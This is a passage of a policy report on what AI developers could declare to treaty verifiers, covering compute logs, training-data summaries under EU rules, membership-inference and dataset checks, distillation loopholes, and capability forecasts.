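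Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method would not withstand a determined cheat. With additional measures, they think the error could fall to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, the error for a company with a million H100s would equal 60,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation could perform 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks. A verifier might reliably confirm from the log that the company had halved its capabilities research, but could miss a forbidden run. In a blog version of the same text, Larsen and Dean (2026) acknowledge that they published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

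The log would cover much more than a declaration for each run. Suppose a company has 500,000 chips and uses 50,000 of them for the imaginary run. Over those 35 days, the company has 420 million chip-hours available. If the illustrative shares apply, capabilities research uses about 269 million, and the declared run accounts for 42 million. The rest could include failed experiments, data generation and AI agents writing research code, none of which would appear in the declaration of a finished model.

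The log is less useful for establishing the facts of a particular run. It has no field for the chips' location. Its research entries list code and datasets but not the model a job produces, so an auditor would have to piece a training run together from the links between jobs. Companies could fix this by giving each declared run a number and logging that number with every job that contributed. The declaration would then describe the run in detail, and the log would show what else the chips did.

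### What dates and logs give away

A competitor that can guess a release date from the end of training may rush to release its own model first. Belfield notes that competition policy sometimes treats release dates and cost structures as sensitive information. The dates lose most of their value to competitors once the model is on sale, so disclosing exact dates in a final account is less of a problem than disclosing a forecast. A forecast can give a range, since faults and late decisions make a precise date unreliable.

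A full log is far more sensitive than the published percentages. Its code and dataset entries would show which ideas a company is testing, which it has dropped and where it is putting more chips. Customer transcripts also raise privacy problems. The percentages still reveal something, because a competitor who saw capabilities research rise from 40% to 60% over two months could reasonably expect a major new model. A shorter log with chip-hours, times and broad categories might be enough for a treaty that only needs to find large undeclared runs, but the verifier would then depend more on meters to check the categories.

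Evaluators gain the most from having dates in advance, because they can reserve staff. Belfield suggests that this might even shorten the evaluation, which could let a safe model go on sale sooner. Evaluators mainly need to know when the developer will finalise the weights, and a forecast accurate to within a week or two is probably good enough for booking staff. Schools, job centres and retraining providers could also use the dates to prepare.

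## How much must be said about the training data?

A developer can describe its training data by giving a single number, giving the share of each broad category, naming the sources, or handing over every document. The table applies these four levels of detail to the imaginary run on 50 trillion tokens, with invented shares and sources.

| Level of detail | Example | What a verifier can do with it |
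|---|---|---|
| Volume | 50 trillion tokens, counting repeats | Calculate the compute total, if it also knows the model's size |
| Categories | 75% web pages, 15% code, 0.01% biological sequences, and so on | See which sensitive subjects the developer admits to; compare the larger shares with the model's output |
| Named sources | Dated versions of a public web archive; a licensed news collection | Look up the public sources; question the suppliers of private ones |
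| The data, or a hash of them | All the files, or a short fingerprint of each | Search the files for forbidden material; use the hash to confirm that nobody has swapped them |

### What each level is good for

The compute calculation needs only the volume of the training data, since training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. That volume has to be the number of tokens the model processed, counting repeats. If the developer went through 12.5 trillion distinct tokens four times, reporting only the distinct tokens would cut the calculated total to a quarter.

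Developers seem fairly willing to disclose how much training data they used. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 language models with downloadable weights against 24 criteria. Thirty-seven gave the size of the data, but only three adequately broke it down by subject and two by language. Newer models were not reliably better documented. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the overall score fell 11 times and rose six times. Meta's report on its first Llama model listed the data sources and the share of each, but its later reports give no equivalent list.

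Data categories matter when a rule depends on what the data is about. Belfield's example is biological sequences, which could give a model abilities that are useful for making weapons. Order 14110 set a much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on such data, so the share of sequence data determined which threshold applied. But even a tiny share can be a lot of material. In a dataset of 50 trillion tokens, 0.01% is 5 billion tokens, enough for about 170,000 coronavirus genomes at one token per genetic letter. A developer that put everything below 1% under "other" would hide them, so the rule has to specify which categories need a separate figure however small they are.

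If the declaration names the sources of the training data, the verifier can check them. Baker and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of the data and having the developer show where each piece came from, either by giving its position in a large public dataset or by having the supplier confirm it. Someone could still plant a hidden message in a public dataset. Accepting only old datasets would make that harder, because the cheater would have to plant the message years ahead, but it would also make the models worse.

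A verifier needs the data itself to establish that something is absent from it. A list of categories with no entry for biology shows only that the developer didn't declare any biological data. With the files, an inspector can search for known sequences, check whether the tokens occur about as often as they do in ordinary text, or have an AI model read everything. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheater could disguise the sequences. They suggest storing the files so that inspectors can search them again when their methods improve, which might deter a state from cheating even if today's searches are unreliable.

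A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. A developer that has handed over the hashes can't later present a cleaned-up dataset as the original, although the hashes don't reveal the contents to the verifier. Neither the files nor the hashes show that the developer trained on this data and no other, so the verifier has to compare the data with the model to check that.

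### The EU's public summary

Since August 2025, European law has required any developer that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training data using an official form. This is in addition to the confidential documentation under Annex XI. The table is based on the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

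| Kind of data | What the developer must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| All data | Size within one of three ranges for text, images, audio and video; types of content; languages; latest collection date | Exact volume; share of each source |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones; a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether they are text, images and so on | Names of the licensors and datasets |
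| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Web pages it collected | Names and behaviour of its crawlers (the programs that collect pages); collection period; types of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other 90% of domains; individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services | Amount |
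| Synthetic data | The models that generated them | Amount |
| Anything else | A description | — |

The form also covers how the developer respected requests not to use material for training, and how it removed illegal content. Small companies may list fewer domains.

The size ranges are too broad for checking compute. The largest range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". The imaginary run's model has 200 billion active parameters, so that range shows only that training used more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the true figure. The form is not much better for finding dangerous data. The developer must name a public dataset only if it is large, which means it exceeds 3% of the public data of its type used in training. If 40 trillion of the 50 trillion tokens came from public datasets, the developer could leave out the name of a genome database with up to 1.2 trillion tokens.

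The European Commission left these details out because it wanted to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights without exposing how companies select and mix their data. Its AI Office can check whether a developer has completed the form correctly, but will not check whether a particular work was in the dataset. A developer that breaks the rule can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

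### What developers wrote on the form

The published summaries are evidence of what companies disclose when a form leaves them some discretion. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) split the form into 242 small questions, such as whether the summary names the crawler and whether the name identifies a specific one. One evaluator marked each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and another checked the marks. The marks were combined, with more weight on important questions, into a score for transparency (how fully and clearly the summary gives the information) and one for usefulness (whether people can act on it).

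By January 2026 they could find only four summaries, all from smaller or non-profit developers, plus a similar document from Microsoft.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

In its document, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft did not label the document as the required summary, so the low scores may be a little unfair. Blankvoort and colleagues found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

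A developer can score high without disclosing much. Bria AI declared only licensed data, and the form requires almost nothing about such data, so the company could score well without naming any source. The scores also don't measure honesty, because the evaluators assumed that answers were accurate unless the document contradicted itself. The evaluators chose the weights by their own judgement.

The large companies began publishing their summaries around the time the AI Office gained its power to impose fines, on 2 August 2026. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had suggested that developers were buying time, each waiting for another to publish first. Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, the AI Accountability Lab, counted 39 summaries that month. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80, with another 46 apparently missing. Of the 64 the lab had graded, most of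 the best came from small or open developers. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. On the lab's scale, a C means 50% to 59% and a D+ 40% to 49%.

The enforcement deadline produced more public summaries but not much more detail. According to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form explicitly requires this. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, which left unclear which pages they had used. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, so readers could not tell whether it had. A declaration for a verifier would need narrower questions, such as the exact version of each dataset and a yes or no for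 each filter.

### Testing a dataset against the model

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check whether a declared dataset really produced a model. The developer hands over a training transcript, which includes the data in the order the model saw them, the code and the checkpoints. The verifier then uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For each passage, it calculates:

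memorisation = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on the passage

Lower loss means better prediction, so a positive result means the model predicts the passage unusually well. If the transcript is genuine, memorisation of each stretch of data should jump at the first checkpoint after that stretch and then slowly fade.

The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Testing 1% of the data was enough to expose invented checkpoints and to distinguish honestly reported stretches of training from ones where the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. The tests used about 1.3% as much computation as the training.

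The method also calculates the model's random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset, to prevent a developer from inventing a suitable dataset afterwards. Changing one document would change the entire order, so the order would no longer match the pattern of memorisation in the checkpoints.

Undeclared additions are much harder to catch than omissions, because the verifier can't test for passages it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added 5% of computer code to one stretch of training, the memorisation test missed it. Unusually large changes in the weights revealed the addition, and re-running that stretch confirmed it. They concede that a modest addition to a few stretches would go undetected, which is the most important case for a ban on virus sequences. The imaginary run also uses about 5,700 times as many tokens as their experiment. Memorisation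 was clearer in larger models, up to the billion parameters they tested, but seemed weaker near the end of training.

A verifier that has a suspicious document but no transcript can try membership inference, working out from a model's predictions whether it trained on a particular text. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested this unusually carefully in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, using the same 50 billion tokens in the same order except for a few replacements. The replacements came from 7,814 pairs of documents matched for type, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went into training. They then compared the retrained model with the original, which had seen none of the replacements.

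Even with this near-perfect comparison, the test identified only 3.8% of documents that the model had seen once, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen ones. If a verifier tested 10,000 documents and the model had trained on 100 of them, the test would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag 99. A refined score with a separate setting for each type of document raised the detection rate to 31.4%, still with 1% false alarms. Without a comparison model, the tests did little better than guessing.

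Whole collections are easier to detect, because small signals add up. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection and a 5% risk of a false alarm. It needed 87 pairs when the comparison was a public checkpoint from before the training stage. A verifier that can obtain checkpoints might therefore detect training on a few hundred forbidden files, if it also has similar files that were certainly not in the training data. It needs those files because training on some scientific papers made the model better at predicting all papers from the same archive, and this effect was larger than the extra effect of having seen a particular paper.

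The test caught most documents once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. Post-training erased little of the evidence, with 89% of the average effect remaining after the full official procedure. These results come from one small model and one late stage of training, and each inserted document started at the beginning of a text window, which made detection easier.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that membership inference tests usually can't serve as proof. The accuser has to show how often the test would flag a model that had never seen the data, and usually no such model exists. They recommend planting canaries, which are unique pieces of random text, in the data instead. Suppose the keeper of a restricted virus database writes 1,000 random strings, picks one by chance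 and puts it in the database. A model that wasn't trained on that string would have only a one in 1,000 chance of assigning the highest probability to it. This works only if the keeper planted the string before the developer copied the data, and the developer didn't remove it.

The order of the training data can also serve as evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that use the traces left by training order to check whether one model derives from another. A developer that won't reveal its whole dataset could disclose only part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles. That could help link a declaration to a model, but wouldn't show what else the model was trained on. Cryptographic methods such as *ZKPROV* (2025) are meant to link a model to an authorised dataset without revealing any of it.

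### Estimating the categories from outside

A verifier can check the broad categories of training data without seeing any of it, because a model tends to generate the kinds of text it was trained on. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model without a prompt, and found a correlation of 0.92 between the amount of web-style text in a model's output and the amount in its training data.

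In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) used this idea to estimate each category's share. They have a model write freely, sort the results with a classifier, and correct for the classifier's known mistakes. Suppose the classifier labels 10% of web pages as code and 20% of code as web pages. If it labels 24% of the model's output as code, the true share is 20%, because the 24% consists of 16% that is code (four fifths of 20%) and 8% that is mislabelled web text (a tenth of 80%).

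The accuracy score is the overlap between the estimated and true shares. With six broad categories, the estimates scored about 95% for three of four models and 79% for the other. The score fell to between 62% and 66% with 17 categories, and to 30% with 87 programming languages. Even the best results are less impressive than they look, because web pages made up 81% of the data for OLMo-1B, one of the models, so guessing that it was trained only on web pages would score 81%.

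The method does worst on small categories, which are the ones that matter for biological sequences. Scientific papers made up 2.3% of OLMo-1B's data, but the method estimated 0.09%. It did better in a controlled test on small models, estimating the share of toxic text at 7.9% when it was 5%. It can't find a category that nobody thought to include. Luo and colleagues also warn that heavy post-training may distort the results, and a developer could presumably train its model not to write about a sensitive subject.

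The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, gives a clue about the training data that is easier to get. Developers usually build one by repeatedly merging the most common pairs of characters in a sample of text, so the order of the merges reflects what the sample contained. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used this order to estimate that 39% of the sample for OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer was not in English. But the sample may not match the training data, and a developer could use another company's tokenizer.

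### Data that the developer's own models produce

These methods mostly assume that the data existed before training. Much of the newer data comes from AI models, which makes both its volume and its source hard to state. In the earlier example, a model generated 100 trillion synthetic tokens and the developer kept 10 trillion. The compute total may have to count all 100 trillion, while the description of the training data should count only the 10 trillion kept, so a declaration should give both numbers.

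Synthetic text comes partly from the model that wrote it and partly from the instructions and documents that model received. If the developer had a model rewrite a banned textbook, the result might not contain a single sentence from the original. The EU form deals with this by requiring information about unreleased models that generated the data, sometimes including what they were trained on. Baker and colleagues would have the developer supply the program that produced the data so a verifier can see how it works. They note that the program could itself hide forbidden content, so inspectors would have to examine it too.

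In reinforcement learning, the model generates most of the text during training. Suppose a developer writes 100,000 tasks of 1,000 tokens each, and the model makes 1,000 attempts at each task, averaging 10,000 tokens per attempt. The tasks contain 100 million tokens and the attempts contain a trillion. The tasks and the program that scores the attempts probably reveal more about what the model is learning, but they make up only about a ten-thousandth of the volume. A few hundred tasks about modifying viruses would be too small a share to show up in a table of percentages.

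For this stage, the declaration could give the number of tasks by subject, who wrote them, how the developer scored the attempts, and how many tokens the model generated and learned from. The verifier would have fewer ways to test these claims. Choi and colleagues' data-order check doesn't apply, because nobody can fix the order of attempts the model hasn't made yet. Developers could hash each batch of attempts as the model produces it, which would at least prevent them from rewriting the record later.

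### What disclosure costs, and who else wants the information

A company that has paid for exclusive material, or found a neglected source, loses some of its advantage by naming it, as Belfield points out. The exact mixture is also valuable, because working out good proportions takes many experiments. Broad categories are less sensitive, since a competitor can already roughly estimate them from a model's output. The total volume reveals little about the data, but a competitor who also knows the total compute can work out the number of active parameters.

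Naming the supplier of licensed data would reveal a private deal and invite competitors to approach the same supplier. The EU form therefore requires very little information about this data, on the grounds that the rights holders already know it is being used. That makes sense for copyright but not for a safety rule, since a company could legally license dangerous biological data.

Privacy is mainly a concern when inspectors ask for the data itself, which may include customers' conversations and personal details from websites. A company can disclose that it trained on conversations from its chatbot without showing any of them.

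Copyright probably has the greatest influence on what companies publish. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits appeared in any of the summaries. The companies were probably following legal advice, though a company may also deny having used the source. The risk of a lawsuit matters to developers, but it is a poor reason for keeping the public uninformed, because authors can't sue over unlawful use of their work if they don't know about it. That risk also gives developers a reason to be less candid with a safety verifier. A treaty could reduce this problem by barring the use of its declarations in copyright cases.

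The public wants the same facts for other reasons. The European Commission mentions people who want to know whether a company used their personal data, businesses that need to know how well a model covers their language, and researchers who study a model's flaws. These groups mostly need names and plain descriptions, whereas an inspector looking for virus sequences has little use for a list of news sites.

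## Does a verifier need the architecture and training method?

A description of the architecture and training method can range from one number, the count of active parameters, to the full training code. A verifier needs only a few of the shorter items to check a compute total. The longer items matter if a rule restricts how developers train their models, and they include some of a laboratory's most valuable secrets.

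### What each part is good for

| Part | What a verifier can do with it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Calculate the compute total from the model and data | Roughly what the model costs to run |
| Total parameters | Check the size of the weights file | The memory needed to run the model |
| Number format | Find the right peak speed for the chips | Which precision works in a large run |
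| Model type | Choose the right formula for compute | Usually little |
| Share of reinforcement learning | Check a rule on training methods | Where the developer is putting its effort |
| Detailed settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate | Count operations more exactly; repeat part of the run | The results of expensive experiments |
| Code | Repeat part of the run; look for forbidden methods | Nearly the whole method |
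| Earlier models used | Find compute spent before the run | Unreleased models; use of rivals' models |

The formula for training compute uses the number of active parameters, which is also the most sensitive figure that the compute check requires. The compute needed to generate each token is proportional to this number, so a rival who knew it could estimate what the developer spends on each answer. The total number of parameters isn't in the formula, but it shows how large the weights file should be. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 3.2 terabytes, so an inspector who receives a file a tenth of that size probably has a different model.

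The model type matters because the factor of six doesn't apply to every network. Some image models apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, so their compute depends heavily on the picture's size. Developers also sometimes freeze part of a finished model while they teach it a new skill, such as interpreting images. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter instead of six. If the developer had frozen half of the imaginary model's 200 billion active parameters, the run would have used 5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^25.

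A verifier with the full design could use a program called a FLOP profiler to count the operations more exactly. Erben and colleagues would ideally have developers supply a formula for each training stage, linked to supporting documents. But the gain in accuracy, about 6% for Llama 3.1 405B, is too small to justify requiring every developer to disclose the number and width of the layers, though it could determine whether a run close to a threshold exceeds it.

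### Limits on reinforcement learning

According to Shavit, a verifier monitoring a run could establish what share of its training steps use reinforcement learning. Shavit gives the example of a rule for models that have received more than a set amount of reinforcement learning for writing code, which would bar developers from training them beyond a set score on chosen tests. The concern is that a model trained heavily to write and run code might find and exploit security flaws by itself.

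The share of steps is a poor measure for such a rule. Suppose the developer follows the imaginary pre-training run with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates 20 trillion tokens and learns from 2 trillion of them. Generating takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and learning takes 2.4 × 10^24. If all steps are the same size, reinforcement learning accounts for about 4% of the steps and of the tokens the model learned from, but 15% of the compute. A declaration should therefore give the FLOP for this stage, including those used to generate the attempts.

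The hardware method can't easily supply that figure. Erben and colleagues note that a chip's utilisation records don't separate two programs running on it at once. The developer would have to run reinforcement learning on separate chips, which might slow the run, or report the active parameters and tokens for each stage. A rule on method therefore makes it harder to avoid reporting sensitive model figures than a simple cap on compute does.

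It is also unclear what counts as training to write code. A model may solve a maths problem by writing a short program, and the developer could honestly file that task under mathematics. To check the classification, an inspector would need to see the tasks and the program that scores the model's attempts.

A developer could also get around the limit without making a false statement. It could train one model with reinforcement learning, have that model write solutions to millions of programming tasks, and train a second model to imitate those solutions. The developer could then truthfully declare zero reinforcement learning for the second model. A verifier can catch this only if the declaration lists the earlier models that contributed to the new one.

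### Compute spent on earlier models

A developer can build on older models in several ways. It may start from the weights of an existing base model, merge the weights of several models, or train the new model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is called distillation. In each case, the new run avoids repeating some of the computation used to train the older models.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) shows how compute added after the initial training run can go uncounted toward a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and later gives it another 8 × 10^25 FLOP of general training. The model has then received 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but neither run exceeds 10^26. Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether developers had to add the two amounts together. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed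 in 2024, would have covered large fine-tuning runs, but apparently only if the starting model was already above 10^26.

European guidance closes most of this gap. The European Commission treats all later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. It also counts the compute used to produce any weights that the developer merged or started from. This includes model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expansion saves 20% to 76% of the compute.

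The guidance is looser when another company modifies the model. That company normally takes on a developer's legal duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the original compute. For the imaginary model, the limit would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the limit for a model classed as posing systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that added 10^25 FLOP to the imaginary model would therefore take on the duties only if it didn't know the original total and couldn't estimate it. Four companies could each add 30% of the original compute in turn, more than doubling the total, without any of them exceeding the limit. If every declaration named the base model and its compute, a verifier could add up the compute used across the whole chain of modifications.

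Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that American rules count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They start from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Under this law, reducing the error by 2%, the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable, takes about 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). This threshold would spare regulators from tracking every small change. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone.

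However, some small changes matter. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. A percentage is a reasonable way to decide who must file a declaration, but anyone who files one should name the base model, however little training they added.

### What distillation hides

Distillation is harder to account for because the teacher's weights never enter the new model and the European total leaves out the teacher's training. In experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. At that rate, a developer could match the imaginary model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

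They recommend that regulators allow for distillation reducing training compute by up to about ten times. The evidence for that figure is weaker, since several of their examples show only that a student was much smaller than its teacher, not that it was equally capable. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure these savings. Multiplying every distilled model's compute total by ten would overstate many of the totals, so it seems better to declare the teacher separately and leave the total unadjusted.

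A model can learn from many teacher models. To improve Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, the research institute AllenAI collected answers from a pool of outside models as well as its own. Another model, such as GPT-4o, scored the answers, and Tülu learned to prefer the better ones. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training, and the average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. UltraFeedback, a dataset of this type, drew on 17 models, many from companies that had not disclosed their compute.

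The entry should therefore cover only models whose outputs the developer deliberately used as training text or whose scores guided training. It can't cover every AI-written page in a web archive, because nobody can reliably identify them all. It should also leave out models that only helped engineers write the training program, since that use is now routine.

### The American charges of September 2026

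Naming a teacher model can also amount to admitting misconduct. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. It acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate technique but alleges that these companies broke the American firms' terms of use and evaded their regional restrictions, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

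Some details of the advisory are doubtful. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for the V3 and R1 models from late 2024 to mid-2025, yet lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers. Those models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's first release. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list can't be right for the originals.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. A compute total also fails to reflect the value of that data, even if it includes the compute used to generate it. A teacher with 200 billion active parameters would use about 4 × 10^21 FLOP to generate 10 billion tokens, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the imaginary run, so including it would leave the total almost unchanged. A developer using a rival's model as the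 teacher would also have to guess the figure, since it seldom knows the model's size.

A Chinese developer that named Claude as a teacher would confirm the American charge. If the charge was true and the developer left Claude out, its declaration would be false. American companies might also dislike the entry, because it could reveal a powerful teacher model they had never released.

A treaty could forbid governments from using the entry in trade disputes or sanctions, though a government that had already made the accusation might not be trusted to comply. The developer could instead leave out the teacher's name and declare only whether it owned the teacher, how many tokens it used and for which skills. A verifier would then know that the compute total didn't fully account for what the model had gained from the teacher, but couldn't ask the teacher's owner to confirm the declaration. Even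 the owner's records might not settle the matter, because the Chinese companies sent requests through intermediaries that hid where they came from, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI.

### Would a coarse description be enough?

A rival has to buy chips, but it can copy a better training method almost for free once it knows how the method works. The code and detailed settings are therefore especially valuable if many recent gains came from better algorithms, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said. A leak could also weaken the treaty. If a leaked method cut the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds, anyone could match the imaginary model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a cap on compute would allow more capable models than intended.

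The European procedure supports keeping the description short. A developer that notifies the European Commission of a large model must give a compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it made it. If the developer argues that the model is not among the most advanced, the Commission also strongly advises it to give the architecture, number of parameters and training techniques. This gives developers that want an exemption a reason to reveal more, while letting others say less. It works partly because the Commission has legal powers to demand information later.

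Baker and colleagues argue for more detail. In their view, most rules pose the same basic problem of identifying the model, data and code that a developer used so that a verifier can test them. A phrase like "a language model with some reinforcement learning" could describe training a model to converse politely or to break into computers. A verifier can't rerun the training from that description, and would struggle to prove it false. Broad labels also go out of date, and a developer with a new method could choose whichever existing label attracts the least attention.

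For a cap on compute, a short declaration provides most of the value of a full one. It would state the model type, the active parameters, the number format and the FLOP for each stage, and name the base and merged models. Also disclosing the developer's code would make the total only slightly more accurate, at a much greater risk. But enforcing a limit on reinforcement learning for code depends on what the model learned from the tasks. The verifier therefore needs access to the tasks and scoring programs, preferably through a method that keeps them confidential, or it has to accept the developer's own classification.

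## Should capabilities and evaluation results be declared?

Most regulators care more about what a model can do than about how its developer trained it. A developer could declare the model's capabilities directly, as a forecast before the training run, measurements during it, or test results once the weights are final. Each of these could inform a different decision.

| When | What the developer could declare | Decisions it could inform | Main weakness |
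|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Expected scores on named tests; whether the model may reach a risk threshold | Whether the run may start; how well to protect the weights; how many testers to book | There is no model to test yet |
| During training | Loss and test scores at checkpoints | Whether to continue, pause or call in outside testers | Later training may change the result |
| After training | Evaluation results for the final weights | Whether the company may use or release the model, and with which safeguards | Scores depend on the test and the tester |

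### Why measure capability directly?

Compute thresholds are only a stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act is concerned with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those of the most advanced models. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring these with existing tests, such as HumanEval for programming and GPQA Diamond for science. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, would find the weighted combination of scores that best captures how models differ. The regulator would base the threshold on a reference model of its choice.

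The size of a pre-training run was already becoming a less reliable guide to a model's capabilities in early 2025. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws in the United States, Europe, Britain and China largely assumed that bigger pre-training runs would produce better models, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. Caputo also suggested that pre-training might be reaching its limits. Results from 2026 contradict that suggestion, but the point about reasoning still holds.

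Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models use less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, so a verifier who sees only compute totals could miss much of this progress.

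### How good are the forecasts?

A developer can forecast a large model's scores by training a series of small models and extending the trend. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) tried this on eight standard tests, for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the real score on four of the tests and off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four.

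Suppose a rule applies to any model that scores 50% on a certain test, and the developer forecasts 46%. An error of 6.9 points would put the real score at about 39% or 53%, so nobody could tell from the forecast whether the rule will apply. The larger model in that experiment used about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 150 times less than the hypothetical run of 6 × 10^25. The tests included multiple-choice ones such as MMLU, which are very different from the tasks that worry regulators, like breaking into a computer network.

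In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods for forecasting the performance of AI agents, which carry out longer tasks with some independence. Some methods predict a test score directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score. The researchers checked the methods by using them to predict the scores of models that already existed.

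A declaration could include the same check. The developer would name its forecasting method and report how far its previous forecasts had missed. If they had missed by up to ten points, a regulator would treat the 46% as a reason to prepare for a model above the threshold. Booking testers or tightening security does fairly little harm if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Refusing permission for a run does far more, and a forecast this rough probably could not justify refusal on its own.

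### Pre-training loss as an entry

During a run, the developer can replace some of this guesswork with measurements. The LessWrong post *When training AI we should escalate the frequency of* suggests that developers who have changed their methods should first train with much less compute than the leading model used, then pause to measure the new model's loss and abilities. They could stop if it was already far ahead.

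Pre-training loss is the cheaper of the two to measure. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a text, you look up the probability that the model gave to that token after reading the ones before it. You then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

If the model assigned probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to three correct tokens, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) ÷ 3, or about 0.77. A perfect predictor would score zero. Researchers also call this number log-perplexity.

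In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own record as a first step (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. An unreleased model has reached 0.732, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發*, 2026). GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a 40% chance, and the unreleased model gives it 48%.

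Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to this record for METR, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) thinks METR should have considered a more mundane explanation for the acceleration. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pre-training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but if it did, much of the acceleration could be a one-off.

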